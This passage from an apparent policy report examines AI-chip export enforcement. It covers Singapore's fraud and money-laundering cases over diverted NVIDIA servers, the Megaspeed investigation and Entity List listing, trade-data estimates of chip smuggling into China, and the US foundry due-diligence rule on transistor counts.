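Shi's 41 charges, dated 13 November 2026, extend the case to the next buyers in the chain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi is charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

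This use of money-laundering law could matter a good deal for export enforcement. A second buyer usually has no contact with Dell or Super Micro, so prosecutors have no false statement to charge. But if the first buyer got the servers by fraud, the servers are proceeds of crime, and anyone in Singapore who knowingly takes them could be prosecuted. Prosecutors must first establish the original fraud, so if the case against Aperia fails, the case against Shi probably fails too.

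If the 917 servers were eight-chip H100 systems, at about $300,000 each, they would cost around $275 million, close to the $250 million that prosecutors linked to Wei and Woon. However, police have not named the chip model, and the two figures may not describe the same servers.

Police also targeted the money. They barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

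Five people and six companies now face charges, but there appears to be no verdict as of early December 2026. The courts have therefore not yet tested the reading of section 424B on which the case depends, at least for AI servers. Prosecutors have not accused NVIDIA, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Police began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company incorporated in Singapore, in the same month as the raids, but this investigation has progressed much less. The most detailed account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement of 12 November. Police suspected false declarations in connection with server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to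 Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Later that month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

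Singapore says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed from that inspection on 24 June 2025. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months. Each probably held records that the other needed. The ministry calls the visit a "voluntary" post-shipment verification, while the American statement calls it an "enforcement action". Neither government appears to have published what the inspectors found.

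Singaporean police interviewed Huang on the same day and impounded her passport. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and those they went to in order to test the declarations made in Singapore. They particularly wanted information from Super Micro, which the ministry says gave "limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors asked US officials for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025. From September, the police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times, but the ministry says this produced little.

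The American statement does not address this complaint. The response may have been poor because US prosecutors were working on their own case about Super Micro servers, which they made public only in March 2026. Prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence before they bring charges, but that would not explain why the help was still limited in November.

In February 2026 police and prosecutors concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Police gave her a stern warning and returned her passport after eight months, and Singapore barred her from coming back.

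That finding did not clear the company or its other managers. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Even with good evidence, prosecutors would have to get these people back to Singapore before trying them.

Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). It also says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The census could be useful evidence if the firm compared every chip's serial number with NVIDIA's sales records and published the result. A simple count would be much weaker evidence, particularly since Megaspeed is paying for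 it.

### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies are "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion took place. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters story, makes the stronger claim that US authorities allege Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

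The United States could act against Megaspeed while Singapore could not because a committee of US officials can list a company based on what it might do, whereas a Singaporean court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that somebody committed an offence. The American method is faster, at least in principle, and it works on people who have never been to Singapore. It is also easier to get wrong, and an innocent company has to persuade the same officials to remove it.

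BIS was not especially fast in this case. It listed Megaspeed 17 months after the inspection, well after NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company. The listing can stop Megaspeed from lawfully buying replacements and American spare parts, but it does little about chips the company already has and does not bring back servers that have already left.

### Where fraud law works and where it fails

Fraud law works best when the evidence of the lie is in Singapore. Aperia allegedly told suppliers that it would be the end user. Invoices and bank transfers in Singapore could show that it sold the servers to someone else, whatever happened to them in Malaysia. The Megaspeed inquiry depends on where the servers went after Malaysia, which Singaporean records cannot show. This is probably one reason why the Aperia investigation has led to charges against five people and the Megaspeed inquiry has led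 to none.

Shanmugam acknowledged in March 2025 that "we have no visibility beyond our borders". Malaysia might have struggled to help even if it had cooperated fully, because its government does not know who imports AI chips.

Fraud law is also limited because it provides no way to detect the deception. Aperia's alleged deception lasted about 15 months and ended only after an anonymous tip-off. Customs officers have no reason to see what a buyer writes to Dell, and Dell may not learn that a server has moved unless the server needs a repair. By the time police have enough evidence for a charge, the servers are likely to be in another country.

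Fraud is also harder to prove when the supplier is dishonest, as alleged in the US case over Super Micro servers. If a seller's manager knows who the real buyer is, the defence can argue that the buyer deceived nobody. Prosecutors could answer that the seller's compliance staff were deceived, but they would need evidence from inside the company.

Fraud law also does not cover sales and rentals in which nobody lies. If a data-centre company in Singapore tells its supplier that it plans to rent accelerators to a Chinese internet company, and the supplier ships them anyway, there is no false representation, though the November 2026 US rule may require an American licence.

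Requiring a permit for every accelerator leaving Singapore would fill some of these gaps. Exporters would have to name the end user before shipment, and sending the servers without a permit would be an offence whatever the exporter had told Dell. Officials would also learn which companies were exporting accelerators. Any false statement about the end user would be in the government's own files, so prosecutors would depend less on a supplier like Super Micro to prove what the buyer had said.

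Permits would not have solved the main problem in the Megaspeed case. Police already had declarations made in Singapore, but could not establish whether the declarations were false without records from abroad. Exporters can also make false statements in permit applications.

Fraud law should cover a false statement made in Singapore even if the servers fly directly from Taiwan to another country, as most of the chips billed in Singapore do, while an export permit covers only goods that leave or pass through Singapore. Fraud law also adds no paperwork for honest traders, and its 20-year maximum sentence is ten times the maximum for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, Singapore's existing permit law.

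Police have not announced charges under that act, although a server with eight H100 chips should need a permit under it. The exporters may have obtained permits, or the servers may have held other chips. The customs investigation announced in February 2025 does not appear to have led to charges either.

Shanmugam said in 2025 that Singapore's laws were already adequate but difficult to enforce across several countries. He did not rule out new laws. A permit requirement for all accelerators would probably have to use the American performance thresholds, which would bring Singapore much closer to enforcing another country's unilateral controls.

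### The mechanism under negotiation

In November 2026 Singapore and the United States began to address the lack of shared information. On 16 November Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that the two governments had agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). The next day Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary responsible for BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips.

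The prime minister gave the clearest description of Singapore's position on 24 November, the day after the Entity List decision. Wong Pei Ting (2026), in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, quotes him as saying that Singapore was working with Washington "to facilitate information sharing" and on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". The prime minister repeated that Singapore would not enforce American controls itself.

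Officials have made only those two elements public, and neither government appears to have published any terms. The most likely form is more visits like the one to Megaspeed in June 2025, with Singaporean officials arranging access and American officials inspecting. It is unclear whether BIS could inspect a company that refused, or whether Singapore would hand over customs records routinely or only on request.

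How much information the United States would share with Singapore is also unclear. When a reporter asked about American help with Singapore's own investigation, the prime minister replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." If information flows mainly to Washington, BIS will find it easier to refuse licences and list companies, but Singaporean prosecutors will be no better able to convict anyone. They would need supplier records and serial numbers from the United States, and evidence from Malaysia of what left that country. An agreement between Singapore and Washington cannot by itself supply the Malaysian evidence.

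## Estimating diversion from trade data

Even governments that share few shipment records with one another publish trade statistics. Researchers have used these statistics, along with court cases and press reports on Chinese chip dealers, to estimate how many AI chips reach China in breach of US controls. Their estimates range from a few dozen chips to more than a million, largely because the researchers counted different things.

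### Two records of the same trade

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice in official statistics, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Economists call such paired records mirror data. If traders in Malaysia hide or mislabel what they send, Malaysia's export figure will be lower than China's import figure.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 10,700 eight-chip H100 systems at about $300,000 each, or 85,000 chips. If Chinese buyers declared a black-market price 50% higher, it would pay for about 57,000 chips.

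The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A trader in Malaysia has a reason to disguise the goods, but Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States controls. Chinese importers also need a customs record to reclaim value-added tax, so they have some reason to declare the servers properly.

The result depends on which tariff codes count as servers. AI hardware may fall under 8471.80, which covers other computer units, as well as the codes for complete servers and for parts. The chip-policy researcher Lennart Heim saw a pattern consistent with AI chips in Taiwan's exports under 8471.80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If Malaysia records a shipment as parts and China records it as servers, a gap appears even though both countries recorded the shipment. Comparing the two countries' totals across all the plausible codes would show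 how much of the gap comes from this. However, some wrong codes are deliberate, since smugglers also use false descriptions.

Two countries' figures rarely match exactly even for honest trade, so a gap also needs to be compared with a baseline. This could be the mismatch for the same goods before the US controls of October 2022, or the mismatch between China and a server exporter that nobody suspects of diversion. The figure of more than $3 billion leaves at most $0.2 billion of the $3.2 billion gap for ordinary mismatch. "Consistent with" is the right wording because smuggling would produce this gap, but other things could too.

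### Innocent explanations for the gap

Freight costs explain very little of the gap. Export statistics usually value goods at the point of departure, while import statistics add freight and insurance. Adding 10% to Malaysia's $0.6 billion for these costs still leaves a gap of more than $3.1 billion. For AI servers worth $2,300 per kilogram, air freight at $10 per kilogram would add less than 0.5% to their value.

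Ordinary servers traded under the same code don't explain the gap either. Some of China's $3.8 billion probably has nothing to do with AI, but honestly declared shipments of ordinary servers should appear in both countries' figures. It would take 320,000 servers at $10,000 each to fill the gap over two years.

Transit cargo is a better explanation. Export figures normally exclude goods that are only passing through a country. If servers fly from Taipei to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia may correctly record no export, while a Chinese importer may name Malaysia as the source. Goods held in a free zone can also be missing from the export figures, depending on how statisticians treat the zone. Even if the figures were correct, a shipment of servers containing controlled accelerators would still have needed an American licence.

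The way China assigns imports to countries could matter most. Like most countries, China records imports by where the goods were made, while exporting countries record exports by their known destination. Suppose a factory in Penang sells $100 million of ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them in Shenzhen. Malaysia records the servers as exports to Hong Kong, and China records them as imports from Malaysia. This creates a $100 million gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia, even though no one misreported the trade.

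The same rule also complicates the smuggling explanation, because China should list a Taiwanese-made server under Taiwan even after it passes through Malaysia, unless the importer declares otherwise. The $3.2 billion gap could therefore include legally traded servers made in Malaysia and leave out smuggled Taiwanese ones. Including Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong in the comparison would help, though Hong Kong is itself a smuggling route. Comparing value per kilogram would help more, because it separates AI servers from ordinary ones. Until someone publishes those checks, the gap gives Malaysian customs good reason to investigate but is a poor measure of how much was smuggled.

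### Epoch AI's wider estimate

Mirror data can cover only one pair of countries at a time, and only declared goods. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all routes into China. It estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

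The researchers made the estimate twice, once from chips leaving legitimate suppliers and once from chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The supply-side estimate is based on alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost 90% of that. The Megaspeed figure comes from a stock check. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may never have gone to China, so the model varies the number that did from zero to 50,000. For Super Micro, it counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

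The model then allows for false allegations and undiscovered cases. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle values are 80% for the accuracy of the reports and 25% for the share of smuggling that anyone detects:

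190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side. The simplified calculation gives 190,000 if the detection rate is 80% and 1.5 million if it is 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

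For the resale side of its model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. At 1,600 chips each, 75 dealers would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which would bring the total smuggled to about 146,000. Reporters can find dealers fairly easily because dealers want customers, but dealers may exaggerate their sales or advertise the same stock as each other. The resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

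To combine the two sides, the model repeatedly takes a random value from each and averages them, giving more weight to the supply side. Averaging narrows the range, which is why the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either side's (180,000 and 230,000). Narrowing the range this way assumes the two sides are independent, but they rely partly on the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

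### Rival estimates

Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
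|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power. The two earlier estimates together come to about 378,000 chips, compared with 466,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, which have more computing power per chip, and that the Blackwell generation made up about half of the chips in 2025.

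Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from the same work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate, measured in power. It estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million H100s. If all the servers held B200s instead, at about 14 kilowatts each, the total would be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, which is above Epoch AI's upper bound. However, the article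 was published in December 2026 and may count chips that arrived that year, while Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

### Shipments that name the chip

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, counted only transactions it could document. It searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

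In Southeast Asian trade data, the researchers also found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That average is a little less than the price of one eight-chip H100 system, so most shipments were probably small. The US licence requirement for five countries in November 2026 did not include India.

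C4ADS believes its totals are almost certainly too low. It examined only about six months of government records and counted chips only when a document named them. This method would miss a university's order for a "high-performance server" or a smuggler's shipment declared as "electronic components."

Labels can also be wrong. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner, describes two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in early 2025. They were labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The H100 is not part of GeForce, NVIDIA's gaming brand, so the second label must be at least partly wrong. Such records are good leads, but an investigator would need a serial number or a photograph to know what was shipped.

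### Estimates and seizures

The two seizures by Malaysian customs at Kuala Lumpur airport were worth about $25 million together, more than all 50 shipments that C4ADS found but far less than the broader estimates.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian customs | June and October 2026 | Servers seized at the airport | 102 servers; $25 million |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chips in Chinese procurement records | 56 chips; $1.7 million |
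| C4ADS | 2023–2025 | Shipments whose records name the chip | 50 shipments; $13.4 million |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures | $3.2 billion |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | All chips smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (median) |

None of the estimates covers all of 2026, the year of both seizures, so any seizure rate is hypothetical. If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, and smuggling continued at the same yearly pace, customs seized about 1.6% of a year's smuggled trade through Malaysia. Depending on the model, 102 eight-chip servers would hold about 800 to 1,900 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is at most 0.4% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates reached China by all routes in 2025.

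A seizure rate this low can be consistent with Epoch AI's detection rate of 25%. Customs has to find a server while it is still in the country, but an investigator who catches one smuggler can uncover years of earlier shipments from that person's invoices. In Singapore's fraud cases, for example, police made the first arrests only after most of the alleged deception had taken place. Epoch AI counts the chips in the charges against Aperia's managers and Li Ming as about 15,600 H100-equivalents, or 2% of its median total.

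### The surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

In 2025 many observers took a sudden rise in Malaysia's imports as a sign of smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* put the April figure at $2.74 billion. The article calls these goods "GPUs" (graphics processors), but the Taiwanese figures cover all of tariff heading 8471, which also includes laptops and tablets.

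The timing fits more than one explanation. Exports first jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese buyers may have turned to smugglers, but Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips also had a reason to rent computing power abroad. In spring 2025, buyers were rushing to import servers before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

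Malaysia was also building data centres quickly. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that they had attracted more than $25 billion of investment in 18 months. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts in June 2025, with another 3 gigawatts under development. If all the computers that Taiwan sent in January, March and April 2025, worth about $5.7 billion, had been eight-chip H100 servers, there would have been 19,000 of them, drawing about 190 megawatts. The planned data centres could have powered many times that number.

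Planned buildings cannot run servers, though, and operating capacity seems to have grown slowly. Teoh put it at 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026, only about 100 megawatts more than *The Diplomat*'s figure from 17 months earlier. The two figures may measure different things, and operators may have had empty halls to fill in 2025. Malaysian factories could also have put some of the imports into products for other countries. Still, the building boom alone does not account for all the servers.

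Many of the servers that stayed in Malaysia probably work for Chinese customers. Industry insiders told Teoh that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, although NVIDIA limits Chinese business to 49% of the services its cloud partners sell. A single contract can account for a lot of hardware. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent was renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres. At H100 prices, the servers for that deal would cost about $3.75 billion, more than Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in April 2025.

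Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, describes the rise in trade through Singapore and Malaysia as part of a "black compute network", its term for both the overseas data centres and the server supply chains that give Chinese organisations access to restricted chips. Before the November 2026 US rule, renting a chip in Johor was generally lawful, but sending it to Shenzhen without a licence was not. Import figures look the same in both cases, so to distinguish rental from diversion, Malaysian officials would have to compare the servers each company imported with those still in its data centres, as NVIDIA did with Megaspeed.

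## Checks inside foundries and packaging plants

Trade data cover only chips already made and sold. A company that cannot buy NVIDIA's accelerators can instead design its own and order them from a foundry, if it can hide who they are for. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, appears to have done this on a large scale.

Since 2020 TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. A die is a bare piece of silicon from a finished wafer, which a packaging plant then joins to memory and wiring. According to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026), Huawei got "millions" of these dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that the committee calls a front company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

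TSMC had little guidance for an order like Sophgo's. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A bare die has no memory attached yet, so the warning may not have applied to Sophgo's order. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance thresholds, and that customers might misstate what their chips could do.

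BIS responded in January 2025 with new checks for foundries and packaging plants, which it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). It also added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

### The presumption

The foundry due diligence rule, as lawyers call it, reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging plant that ships an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and must meet the licence requirements for accelerators unless it can rebut that presumption.

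A logic chip processes data rather than storing it. It counts as advanced if the foundry makes it on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or if its transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. The definition sets no minimum size or speed, so a Wi-Fi chip made on a 16-nanometre process starts with the same presumption as an H100.

BIS chose the manufacturing process as the trigger because a foundry always knows which process it is using. A foundry would find it much harder to work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP). It would have to analyse the customer's design file, which its contract may forbid, and even the file may not be enough to determine the TPP.

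The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging plants, and it does not cover complete computers. It mainly matters when a foundry sends wafers or dies to a designer or packager.

### Three ways to clear a chip

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out three ways to rebut the presumption. One relies on the designer's statement about performance, and the other two rely on a transistor count by the foundry or the packaging plant.

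If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", a foundry can accept a datasheet showing that the chip falls below the thresholds. Approved designers have passed a US government review. The original list had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple, MediaTek of Taiwan and NXP of the Netherlands. None was headquartered in Southeast Asia, India, South Korea or Brazil.

Authorised designers have not gone through that review. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, which include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and India. They cannot have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and they must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. This status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. From then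 on, a designer must apply for full approval and stays authorised for only 180 days after applying. A company that applies on 31 December would lose the status on 29 June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

A foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and the other D:5 countries can instead certify that the final package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging plant can do the same if its owner is on a separate list of approved companies. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion for shipments from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

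The simplest way to estimate the count uses the process and the size of the die:

transistor count ≈ transistors per square millimetre × die area

TSMC's 5-nanometre processes, including the one used for the H100, fit up to about 140 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, the H100's 814 square millimetres would hold about 114 billion transistors, well above the actual 80 billion. A designer close to the limit can ask for a more exact count from the design file. The foundry or plant must count the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package, so splitting a big processor into four small dies and packaging them together does not lower the total.

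The 30-billion-transistor limit is a rough guide to AI performance. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 for every billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with about 24 billion transistors would reach the main threshold of 4,800. A chip with about 8 billion would come under the same entry, because its TPP would be 1,600 and its performance density would still be about 19. Either chip would legally be a controlled accelerator, but its transistor count would give the foundry no reason to treat it as one. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of phone processors, which typically have around 20 billion transistors or fewer, but a designer who wanted to evade the controls would deliberately keep the chip below the limit.

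### The lists and the reports

The approved packaging list named 24 companies, including ASE of Taiwan (which has a plant in Penang), Amkor of the United States, KESM Industries of Malaysia, HT Micron of Brazil, and Fabrinet. A company whose ultimate parent is in China cannot join. This rules out TF-AMD, a large Penang packager majority-owned by China's Tongfu Microelectronics. AMD can still vouch for its own ordinary processors there because it is an approved designer.

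Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the authorised designers they supply. Each report covers the designer's products and the quantities sold, and includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. The questions include whether the company lacks a website, whether its address is next to a military site, and whether it is paying more than the market price. The foundry must investigate any "yes" answer before going ahead.

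A well-funded front company could easily give acceptable answers to many of these questions, since websites and company email addresses are cheap. The form's questions about parent companies and about managers who also work for blacklisted firms are more useful. Foundries do not have to file these reports on approved designers, because BIS has already reviewed those designers.

For about 18 months it was unclear how much legal force the presumption had. The presumption matters only if the chip presumed to be an accelerator needs a licence, and for most countries that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Foundries could then argue that they were free to send bare dies to unvetted designers outside China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to reject this reading in a letter that the committee publicised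 in August 2026. He noted that many companies already followed the stricter interpretation.

### The November 2026 changes

The November 2026 US rule stops designers in countries that need a licence for finished accelerators from using a transistor count to clear a chip. The restriction also covers designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade-press report (이, 2026). These designers can now clear a chip only with their own datasheet, and only if BIS has approved them, since companies headquartered in these countries do not qualify as authorised.

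The table shows the position of designers that BIS has not yet approved.

| Headquarters of the designer and its parent | Can its own datasheet clear the chip? | Can a transistor count clear the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Only after US approval | No |
| Vietnam | Only after US approval | No |
| Philippines | Only after US approval | Yes |
| India, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands | Yes, with reports; temporary after 31 December 2026 | Yes |
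| China | No | No |

According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips just under the limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The H100 arithmetic suggests that such a scheme could work, so the American concern is reasonable. But the change was not needed to stop another Sophgo. As an openly Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become approved or authorised, and a die as large as the Ascend's would probably have failed the count. The new restriction is aimed at buyers that hide their Chinese owners better than Sophgo did, but they could still register in the Philippines, where the count remains available.

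### A Malaysian processor packaged in Penang

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur designs a processor for security cameras. It performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 800, half the lowest threshold on the control list. The company orders the chip from TSMC on a 5-nanometre process and wants ASE to package it in Penang. The die measures 150 square millimetres, so the estimated count is:

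150 × 140 million = 21 billion transistors

TSMC had to presume that the chip was an accelerator. Before 19 November 2026, ASE, as an approved packager, could overcome that presumption by certifying that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC could then send the wafers to Penang without a licence, even if BIS did not know of the designer.

ASE can still count the transistors, but its certificate no longer clears the chip because the designer is Malaysian, and a certificate from TSMC would not clear it either. The designer's datasheet shows a TPP of 800, but TSMC can rely on it only if BIS has approved the designer. Until then, TSMC must treat the camera chip as an accelerator, and shipping accelerators to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia now requires a licence.

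BIS's Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception allows companies to send accelerators to private factories outside China for production without an individual licence, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps it. Since January 2025, however, the exception has covered chips of this kind only if an approved or authorised designer created them. TSMC could therefore use it to send NVIDIA's dies to Penang for packaging, but not the much weaker camera chip.

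ASE has a similar problem when it finishes packaging the chips. The presumption that they are accelerators also binds packaging plants, so handing them to the designer in Kuala Lumpur probably counts as an in-country transfer that the licence must cover. The presumption does not bind the designer, which is neither a foundry nor a packager. The designer can therefore classify the chips by their actual performance and sell them to a camera maker in Bangkok without an accelerator licence.

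The designer might avoid some of this by moving the packaging out of Malaysia. If TSMC packaged the chips in Taiwan and shipped them directly to a camera maker in Japan, they would never enter a country with a destination-based licence requirement. A restriction on Malaysian designers may therefore take business away from Malaysian packaging plants.

### Costs and objections

A company that plans several chips is probably better off seeking approval than applying for a licence each time. The applicant must disclose its ownership, the chips it expects to make, their performance and their intended uses. It must also agree to visits by US officials. The reviewing committee considers the home country's export controls and its support for the international control groups. Malaysia does not belong to one of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a Malaysian designer starts with a disadvantage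 that it cannot remove itself. The Malaysian government could help by tightening its permit law, and it has a reason to do so if it wants local companies to design advanced chips.

BIS's estimates of the paperwork look low. In January 2025 it expected the rule to lead to 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. When it extended the deadline in 2026, BIS expected 75 more requests for official opinions, at about half an hour each, and 20 more approved designers. Half an hour may be enough to fill in a form, but not to collect a company's ownership records and chip specifications.

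Delay is likely to cost more than paperwork. BIS postponed the deadline by more than eight months, partly to give itself time to process applications. A small chip designer that misses a camera maker's production date may lose the whole order, while TSMC can sell the factory time to someone else.

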